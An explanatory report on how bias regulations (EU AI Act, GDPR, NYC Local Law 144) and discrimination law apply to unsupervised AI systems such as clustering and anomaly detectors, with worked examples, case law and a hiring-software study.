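Organizations often test their systems for bias only when a rule requires it. Ethics frameworks are mostly voluntary and let the organization choose the test. Regulations are more specific, and an organization with an unsupervised system can meet many of their requirements, such as keeping records of design choices. The hardest requirements to meet are reporting accuracy, which requires outcome labels, and comparing groups, which requires group labels.

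### Voluntary frameworks

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The principles call for fairness, accountability, and enough transparency for people to challenge results that harm them. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer recommendation with similar aims in 2021. Neither document defines fairness with a formula. A developer would need at least group labels to show that an unsupervised system meets these principles.

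The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework in 2023 that divides AI risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) points out that the framework also asks organizations to document a system's purpose, consult outsiders and decide whether to go ahead at all. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment likewise asks whether using AI is justified. An organization can answer these questions without labeled data.

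Ragnedda and Ruiu think such questions matter because an audit may approve an unfair policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. Their example is an American system that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Using a better measure of need would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. That system had outcome labels, but they recorded the wrong outcome. The comparable mistake with an unsupervised detector is to assume that unusual people are suspicious, and comparing flag rates would not test that assumption.

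NIST's separate 2022 publication on bias distinguishes statistical bias from bias in institutions and human judgment, and warns against treating bias as a purely technical problem. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 specification on treating unwanted bias, fits unsupervised systems poorly because it covers classification and regression, which are supervised tasks. IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from the same year, is easier to apply. Developers following it record how they considered bias throughout a system's life, which they can do for a clustering program as well as for a classifier.

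### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed those duties. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

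The Act will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an old CV-ranking tool indefinitely without the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.

The Act covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, but some systems discussed earlier would probably fall outside its high-risk rules. Its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so the Dutch student-grant formula would probably not count as AI. Annex III's credit-scoring entry excludes financial fraud detection, and its insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a detector of suspicious car insurance claims is unlikely to be high-risk. A welfare agency's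 detector is more likely to be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public bodies use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

Providers, the organizations that develop a system or put it on the market, can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk. They can't argue this if the system profiles people, as a program that clusters job applicants normally does.

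### The high-risk duties

The table sets out the main duties and the labels needed to meet them.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Can an unsupervised system meet it? | Label most likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Representative data, stated assumptions and checks for bias | Yes, if the provider knows who is in the data | Group |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Design choices, and accuracy overall and for particular groups | Partly. A clustering may have no accuracy to report | Both |
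| Transparency (Article 13) | Enough information for users to interpret the output | Yes, though embeddings are harder to interpret | Neither |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People who can interpret and override the output | On paper, but they may not know which flags are wrong | Outcome |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | An appropriate level of accuracy | Only where a right answer exists and someone has recorded it | Outcome |

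The data duty suits unsupervised systems better than its technical language suggests. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of a fraud detector would have to write down that it treats unusual claims as suspicious, and a regulator could then ask for evidence. Providers must also look for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations," as when a fraud office trains its next model on the results of its own investigations.

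Training data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the organization will use the system on. This requirement is sensible but may not be enough. The chest X-ray experiments by Meissen and colleagues showed that a provider could match the mix of patients exactly and still produce a detector with more false alarms for women.

The documentation requirement is harder to meet, because the Act's list of required contents includes accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. For a fraud detector, measuring this requires labels for both fraud and group membership. A bank that divides its customers into five clusters could describe its distance measure and its reasons for choosing five, but it would have no accuracy figure for any group. It could report how stable the clusters are, or how well each cluster's centre represents each group,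 though neither is accuracy in the usual sense.

The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, requires human overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly and to stay alert to automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes this bias as overtrust in AI outputs. An examiner may correctly read a high anomaly score as meaning only that a case is unusual, but still needs the results of earlier investigations to judge how often such cases are fraudulent.

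Oversight can also make disparities worse. In the Dutch student-grant case, much of the disparity arose after the automated scoring, when staff chose whom to visit. An organization could meet a formal oversight requirement and still produce a larger disparity than the software would alone.

Public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu explain that this assessment has to identify the affected groups, the risks to them and how they can seek redress. An organization can do this without labels, but it would be guessing at the size of the risks.

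### Permission to use sensitive data

Some group labels are difficult to collect legally in Europe. *EU digital laws* explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age, so an organization faces fewer legal obstacles when comparing flag rates between men and women than between ethnic groups.

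The 2026 amendment to the AI Act broadened the exception for finding and correcting bias, which originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The exception, now in a new Article 4a, also covers deployers (organizations that use a system) and systems that are not high-risk. An insurer could therefore rely on it to check a claims detector that falls outside the Act's main duties. The exception is already in force, more than a year before the high-risk duties begin.

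An organization may process sensitive data to correct bias only if doing so is necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The National Law Review reported in January 2026 that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the requirement of strict necessity.

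Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records can hide real gaps, which would support an organization's case for using real records. But simple counts for each group often work well. If a statistics office can supply them, as Statistics Netherlands did in the student-grant case, an organization may find it hard to argue that it needs each person's ethnicity.

The ban on access by other parties could hinder outside audits. An organization relying on Article 4a can't simply send data on its customers' ethnicity to an independent researcher. It might have to run the researcher's tests itself and send back only the totals, which would let a dishonest organization manipulate them.

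The exception also doesn't supply labels, because people still have to state their ethnicity, and many decline or are never asked. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to check for bias. But Article 4a states that the permission it gives everyone else creates no such duty, so an insurer that suspects its detector is biased may prefer not to check.

### When a score counts as a decision

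Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Organizations have often argued that Article 22 doesn't apply to their software because a person makes the final decision.

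The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

By the same reasoning, a company that sells anomaly scores to insurers could be making automated decisions if the insurers nearly always follow them. The argument would be weaker if investigators often disregarded the scores, or if a high score led only to a quick look at the file. The ruling concerned the probability that someone would repay a debt, and the Court did not consider whether it matters that an anomaly score or cluster is not a probability. The argument does not depend on labels, because Article 22 regulates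 how an organization reaches a decision and does not require the decision to be accurate.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what people can find out about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

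These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating wider amendments to EU data law in April 2026.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a person makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This article is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

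### What an explanation would have to contain

Suppose an insurer scores each claim by its squared distance from the average, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. It investigates any claim that scores above 6. The table shows one claimant's score.

| Feature | This claim | Average | Standard deviation | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €5,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 | 3² = 9 |
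| Days before reporting | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1² = 1 |
| Earlier claims | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 10.25 |

The amount accounts for 88% of the score. With the other features unchanged, the score would have been 6 or less if the amount had been no more than

$$2{,}000+1{,}000\sqrt{6-1.25}\approx €4{,}179$$

The Court suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough. The claimant would also need to know whose claims produced the averages, because a repair bill of €5,000 might be unusual among all drivers but ordinary among drivers of electric cars. The insurer should make clear that the score measures how unusual the claim is. If it has investigated similar claims, it could add what share were fraudulent, but that requires outcome labels.

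Explaining a cluster assignment to someone means explaining both why they were put in that cluster and why the cluster is treated as it is. Suppose a bank clusters its customers by income, with a boundary at €30,000 between two clusters. It could tell a customer earning €29,000 that an extra €1,000 would have put them in the other cluster, but it would also have to explain why only one cluster gets a loan offer. The clustering algorithm doesn't determine who gets an offer, so explaining how it works would leave out the part that matters most to the customer. The boundary also depends on other customers' incomes, so the bank may move someone to a different cluster in the next run even if their own income hasn't changed.

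Embeddings are the hardest to explain, because their individual numbers have no meaning. An employer could instead remove one line at a time from a CV and report how much the applicant's rank changed. That would be understandable, though it could miss effects that arise from several lines together.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organization, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Individual explanations can do this when the data contain a mistake, such as a €500 claim recorded as €5,000. They are much less useful for detecting discrimination. If an insurer flags a claim and tells the claimant that a smaller household would have avoided the flag, the claimant still needs figures for whole groups to find out whether the insurer flags some ethnic groups more than others.

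### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. CIO Dive reported that the city would enforce the law from July 2023.

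The law probably covers many unsupervised tools because its definition includes software based on machine learning or data analytics, and the city's rules mention programs that assign people to groups. But the rules also describe software in which a computer selects or weighs the inputs to improve accuracy. An employer might argue that clustering has no accuracy to improve and so falls outside the law.

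The audit centres on the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio for group } g=\frac{\text{selection rate of } g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, with 100 applicants from each of two groups for each job.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
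|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The impact ratio is demographic parity expressed as a fraction, so an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well. If a tool ranks applicants instead of selecting them, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. An auditor could therefore calculate the ratio for a ranking based on embeddings.

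US employment guidelines traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which gives this the name "four-fifths rule". The difference should also be too large to attribute to chance. A common test divides the gap between two selection rates, *s*₁ and *s*₂, by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants and *p̂* is the overall selection rate. In the finance job, *z* = 0.2/0.069 = 2.9, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With only 10 applicants from each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.71, but *z* would be 0.9 and chance could easily explain the gap. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement.

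*Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audit is also limited to one kind of bias, and to race and gender, so it would not detect discrimination by age or disability. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, and the city's guidance does not let auditors infer them. Employers with too little data can use an audit that combines data from several employers, which creates the problem shown in the last row of the table.

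### Fair on average, unequal in particular jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem occurs in real hiring decisions. The study analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used screening software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and a model then either recommended them or didn't.

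These models were supervised. For each role, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, based on how they played the games. The training labels recorded who held the job, not who was good at it. The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which is above 0.8. But of the 772 positions with enough data to test, 10.6% had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure was 15%. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants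 in those positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Some accounts of the study overstate its findings. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) presents the study as evidence that tools passed audits while screening out Black and Asian applicants. The data end before New York began enforcing its law, and the researchers calculated the pooled ratios themselves, so the result shows only that the software would have looked acceptable in a pooled audit. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, states that the tools increase racial bias. The paper doesn't establish this, because the study didn't compare the software with how those employers would otherwise have screened the same applicants. The researchers also acknowledge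 in the paper that a low impact ratio can justify an investigation without proving that an employer broke the law.

The true number of affected applicants could be higher, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record and the researchers did not guess it. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have performed, so they could not compare error rates between groups. Because the impact ratio uses only screening results, pooling could hide the same kind of disparity in an unsupervised tool, though the study can't show how often that happens.

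Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio separately for each position. They argue that US employment rules already work this way, whereas New York's official example appears to merge data across jobs and employers. The recommendation is sound for jobs with many applicants. For small employers, an auditor may have to choose between a pooled ratio that hides differences between jobs and separate ratios that are mostly noise.

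The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Impact ratios would not detect this harm, because the people rejected everywhere need not belong to any one race or sex. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were unrelated. Employers that all rank CVs with the same pretrained embedding model could create a similar problem, although nobody has measured it on this scale.

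### Weak enforcement

Few employers appear to have published the audits that New York requires. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the others may not use software that the law covers. Since employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, outsiders can't easily tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

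In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a statement republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

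In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what Colorado now requires.

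## Does discrimination law protect people sorted into groups that no law names?

AI regulations mostly set out what organizations must check and disclose. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased system usually has to rely on discrimination law, which protects people on listed grounds such as sex, ethnicity, religion, disability and age. If an unsupervised system's clusters or flags fall mainly on a group protected on one of these grounds, the law can apply even though nobody intended that result. It generally doesn't protect people who have only similar browsing histories in common.

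### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The closest US equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

| | What the claimant must show | How the other side can answer |
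|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Worse treatment than a comparable person, because of a protected ground | Usually only with an exception in the law, such as a genuine requirement of the job |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | The rule has a legitimate aim, and is appropriate and necessary to achieve it |
| Disparate treatment (US employment) | Intentional worse treatment because of a protected trait | The real reason had nothing to do with the trait |
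| Disparate impact (US employment) | A particular practice affects a protected group disproportionately | The practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The claimant can still win by showing a less harmful alternative that the employer refused |

In the EU, the claimant only has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. Unsupervised systems mostly raise questions of indirect discrimination, unless they use a protected characteristic as a feature.

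*Isabel Elbal Moreno v Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social (INSS)* (2012), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how statistics can support such a claim. Elbal Moreno had worked as a cleaner in Spain for 18 years, four hours a week, a tenth of full-time hours. Spain refused her a state pension because it required 15 years of contributions and counted part-time work in proportion to the hours, multiplied by 1.5 as a partial correction. Each of her years therefore counted as 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 years, so she would have needed 15/0.15 = 100 years of such work to qualify. Her pension would then have been €112.93 a month, because its amount also depended on hours worked.

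The rule did not mention sex, but at least 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. The Court held that the rule was unlawful unless Spain could justify it. Spain argued that it needed the rule to protect the pension system's finances. The Court found nothing to show that excluding these workers was necessary, since they had paid contributions and would have received smaller pensions anyway.

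A 2019 press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Spanish legislation on the calculation of retirement pensions for part-time workers*, describes a similar ruling on how Spain calculated the size of these pensions. *Part-time work and retirement in Spain, towards a system without gender discrimination* (Devesa Carpio, Devesa Carpio and colleagues, 2023) reports that Spain has changed its rules after several European judgments.

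An insurer defending an anomaly detector would have to pass the same test. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but to show that the detector is an appropriate way to do it, the insurer would need outcome labels as evidence that unusual claims are fraudulent more often than others. Missing labels usually protect an organization from scrutiny, but at this stage of a court case they could count against it. In the Dutch student-grant case, results from random checks helped show that the risk criteria were unjustified.

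### What a claimant would need to know about a cluster

Elbal Moreno knew which rule had denied her the pension, and national statistics showed whom it affected. Someone in an unnamed cluster may not know which rule affected them or whom else it affected. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, uses the term "algorithmic groups" for groups that AI systems create or use and that do not correspond to any protected group. These include familiar groups such as dog owners and video gamers, but also groups with no everyday description, because a program formed them from pixels, mouse movements or how often people use certain words.

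Suppose a bank clusters 1,000 women and 1,000 men who have applied for loans, and refuses all 100 people in cluster 7. If 80 of them are women, the bank has refused 8% of the women and 2% of the men. A woman could use those figures to bring a claim like Elbal Moreno's without knowing how the program formed the cluster, though getting the evidence would be her main difficulty.

If the cluster contains 50 women and 50 men, the bank has refused 5% of each. She then has no claim for indirect sex discrimination, however poor the bank's reasons were, and more data would not help her.

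Wachter thinks algorithmic groups can rarely be linked to protected ones. The experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt this, because unsupervised representations of census records and chest X-rays contained traces of protected attributes. Some clusters that look meaningless may therefore be skewed enough toward a protected group to support a discrimination claim.

Finding a comparison group is also hard. A clustering program separates people it measures as dissimilar, so the bank could argue that nobody outside cluster 7 is comparable to the claimant. A court does not have to accept the program's measure of similarity, but the claimant would have to propose a better one.

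The bank may also have retrained the program by the time a court hears the case, and cluster 7 may no longer exist. The claimant could still challenge the original decision if the bank had kept the old model and data. But an order to stop refusing people in cluster 7 would achieve little, so the court would have to restrict how the bank forms and uses clusters in general.

EU judges have been reluctant to add protected grounds. Wachter describes a case in which the Court held that obesity is protected only when it counts as a disability. In another case, *Parris*, a pension scheme covered civil partners only if the partnership had begun before the employee turned 60. The claimant could not have met that condition, because civil partnerships were not legal until after he turned 60. The Court found no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, and refused to recognize a combined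 ground. A discrimination claim based on an audit that finds bias only against a combination, such as married women, might fail for the same reason.

Some laws have open lists of protected grounds, but Wachter notes that a new ground has to be comparable to the existing ones. Poverty might qualify, but a cluster of people who move their mouse in similar ways almost certainly would not.

### Profiles that change with the data

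Security researcher Matthias Leese argues in *On security, once more* (2014) that "new profiling" escapes discrimination law because its categories keep changing. His example is an EU proposal to analyze airline passengers' records, including their itineraries and payment details. Officials could compare passengers with a profile written by experts, or use software to search the records for patterns and create new criteria.

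Lawmakers can ban ethnicity or religion from a profile that experts write. When software creates the profile, the category may rest on an accidental correlation, match no real community, and disappear when new data arrive. Passengers may not learn that they were in the category, and would struggle to find out how it arose. The proposal provided for human review, but an officer who sees only a risk level has little basis for disagreeing with it.

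Leese objects that people face searches and delays because of categories they cannot see or contest. He doubts that making algorithms more transparent or reverse-engineering them would be enough, because the systems keep changing and an investigator would see them at only one moment.

Leese's argument has weakened since the EU adopted a directive on passenger records in 2016. *Beyond data protection concerns*, an article on that directive, rejects the claim that analyzing passenger records is discriminatory in itself. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the directive does not allow self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review. Lawmakers and courts can therefore limit how fluid a profile is. Organizations can also save each version of a model, which would let an investigator examine the one that affected a particular person.

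### Artificial immutability

Wachter argues that discrimination law protects people's ability to plan their lives and to obtain goods such as education, work and credit. People can plan only if decisions about them rest on criteria that are stable, transparent, relevant and ethically acceptable. Someone refused a loan because of low income can try to earn more, but someone refused because an algorithm put them in cluster 7 may not know that the cluster exists or how to leave it, so in practice their membership is as fixed as their age. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and attributes it to five features of AI systems: opacity, vague explanations, instability, data that people produce involuntarily or unknowingly, and groups that have no social meaning.

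Transparency would solve only part of the problem. If software tracks applicants' eye movements during job interviews, telling them so does not let them control how their eyes move.

Wachter favors a "right to reasonable inferences" as the remedy. Before using a system, an organization would have to justify its choice of data, and show that the inferences are relevant to the decision and that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could later challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

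An insurer would therefore have to investigate a sample of claims before it used an unsupervised fraud detector. That seems reasonable, since a false flag can delay someone's payment for months. But a bank could not test its customer segments this way, so it would mainly have to justify its purpose and its choice of data.

The theory may also cover too much. Job applicants cannot control an interviewer's impression of them either, and interviewers often explain their decisions badly. Wachter accepts some subjective judgment as a compromise between the interests of applicants and employers. Holding software to a stricter standard therefore needs a further justification. One possible reason is that a single program can make decisions for many employers.

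### Group privacy

Writers on group privacy think the wrong can occur earlier, when an organization creates the profile. Data protection law mainly gives individuals rights over their own data. But a bank can build clusters from some customers' data and then apply them to people whose data it didn't use to build them. Deleting one person's data hardly helps, because removing someone from a cluster of 10,001 people moves its centre by only one ten-thousandth of that person's distance from it.

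In 2017 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that a group assembled by an algorithm has its own privacy interest in how others define it. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has proposed a more practical remedy, in which data protection authorities represent people's collective interests and organizations assess the social effects of profiling before they do it. His proposal is sensible because people can't organize to defend a group they don't know they belong to. However, a privacy right for every cluster would cover those used to advertise shoes as well as those used to decide loans, so regulators would still have to decide which clusters deserve attention.

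### Doesn't every decision sort people?

An obvious objection to these proposals is that every selection sorts people into groups. A lender that prefers high earners disadvantages low earners, and few people think this is discrimination in the legal sense. The law also doesn't ban foolish criteria in general, so a private employer who hires by zodiac sign may be acting legally. The legal philosopher John Gardner, whom Wachter quotes, wrote that we owe nobody a general duty to be rational.

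The law also has good reasons to single out characteristics such as ethnicity and sex. Patrick Shin argues that protected groups have in common a history of serious injustice. Tarunabh Khaitan focuses on whether a group faces substantial and lasting disadvantage, usually in several areas of life. By either standard, being in one bank's cluster 7 is very different from belonging to an ethnic minority. A person in cluster 7 can try another bank, and the first bank's treatment of them doesn't affect where they can live or work.

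If the law protected thousands of temporary clusters, people could challenge almost any decision, and courts would have less time for groups that face disadvantage everywhere. This is a strong argument against adding algorithmic groups to the list of protected grounds. It is weaker against a right to reasonable inferences, which people could use whatever group they belonged to.

Khaitan's standard also covers future disadvantage, so a group with no history of oppression could in principle meet it. For example, if every bank used the same clusters, people rejected for being in cluster 7 would have no other bank to use.

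### When everyone uses the same system

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer does not usually wrong the applicant. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces may miss good candidates, but it does not owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. The moral problem arises when the same arbitrary criterion shuts someone out of many opportunities, because harm on that scale needs a justification and there is none for an arbitrary criterion.

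Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same software, that chance is 20%. The same people can be rejected everywhere even if the software rejects men and women, or Black and White applicants, at equal rates. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend breaking up this pattern, for example by adding some randomness to the decisions.

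Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If it rejects someone everywhere, somebody else gets the job. In their example, three candidates compete for two jobs at different firms. If the firms share a ranking, each candidate comes last in two of the six possible rankings and so has a one-in-three chance of getting no job. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and each candidate gets no job in 12 of them, which is also one in three.

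They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking. But they accept that several different algorithms can combine more information than one algorithm of similar quality.

Their reply works well for jobs, whose number is roughly fixed, but less well for anomaly detection. Suppose ten agencies and insurers screen the same 1,000 people and each investigates 5% of them, for a total of 500 investigations. If their detectors flag people independently, about 400 people face at least one investigation, and only about one person faces more than three. If they all use the same detector, the same 50 people each face ten investigations, though they may have done nothing wrong.

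Organizations that use different software can still exclude the same people. Creel and Hellman also worry about different algorithms based on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research suggesting that systems built on the same pretrained components tend to exclude the same people. The hiring study described earlier found a milder version of this pattern.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recommends that when developers have no good reason for a design choice, they should choose arbitrarily instead of following convention. Banks that cluster their customers could avoid all using the same default settings. One person would then be less likely to get a bad result from every bank, but each decision would also be harder to predict, which is what Wachter objects to. A lender that used a lottery could publish the odds, but applicants would still have no control over the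 result.

Current discrimination law does little to help people who are arbitrarily excluded across a whole sector. A claimant normally sues one employer or lender, which can reply that its rejection alone did limited harm.

### Enforcement in the United States and the EU

The US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into civil rights law in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing rules against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of workplace discrimination, then told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its regulations against unintentional discriminatory effects in federally funded programs.

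An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact, and some states have their own laws. But individuals usually find it harder than a federal agency to obtain a company's records. The order is especially important for unsupervised systems because nobody specifies which patterns they should find, so claimants will rarely find evidence of intent and have to rely mainly on statistics about the systems' effects.

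The EU has been strengthening enforcement. Two directives, which member states had to implement by June 2026, require national equality bodies to have the resources and powers to investigate suspected discrimination and take part in court cases. An equality body is better placed than a single applicant to compare how a system treats thousands of people. The AI Act's wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks could also make it easier to produce figures for each group.

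These measures improve the chances of someone whose cluster is 80% women, but they add no protected grounds. The broader equality directive that the European Commission proposed in 2008, which governments had still not adopted at the end of 2025, would not add any either. It would extend protection on existing grounds, such as age and disability, to areas like housing, but would not change the legal position of people whose cluster has no link to those grounds.

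## Who is answerable for what the system finds?

People whose cluster has no link to a protected ground may have no discrimination claim, but they can still ask who is answerable for what happened to them. Suppose a benefits agency buys an anomaly detector from a software company. The detector gives a high score to a woman who lives with her sister's family and works irregular hours. A caseworker suspends her payments for six weeks, investigates, and finds nothing wrong. Neither the company nor the agency's managers saw her benefits claim, the caseworker didn't choose the detector, and nobody instructed it to look for large households with irregular earnings.

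### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

This definition excludes some things that organizations call accountability. If the agency publishes a description of its detector, it is being transparent, but no particular forum is questioning it. A complaints line that can only apologize also falls short, because the agency faces no consequences. But the consequences don't have to be formal. Many ombudsmen can't impose penalties but still get people redress.

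The agency may have to answer to several forums, which can reach different verdicts. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. For example, an audit office might approve the detector because it recovers more money than it costs, while a court might find it discriminatory.

Accountability differs from blame and legal liability. Blame requires fault, whereas liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, which the law sometimes imposes without fault. A caseworker who carefully followed the agency's rules may deserve no blame and owe no damages, but should still explain why the payments stopped before anyone had checked the claim. An agency that pays a settlement still hasn't accounted for its conduct if it explains nothing.

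### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over responsibility.
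3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

Matthias adds that society is unlikely to give up these machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work. One of his examples is an office elevator that learns from the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually be as short as possible, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

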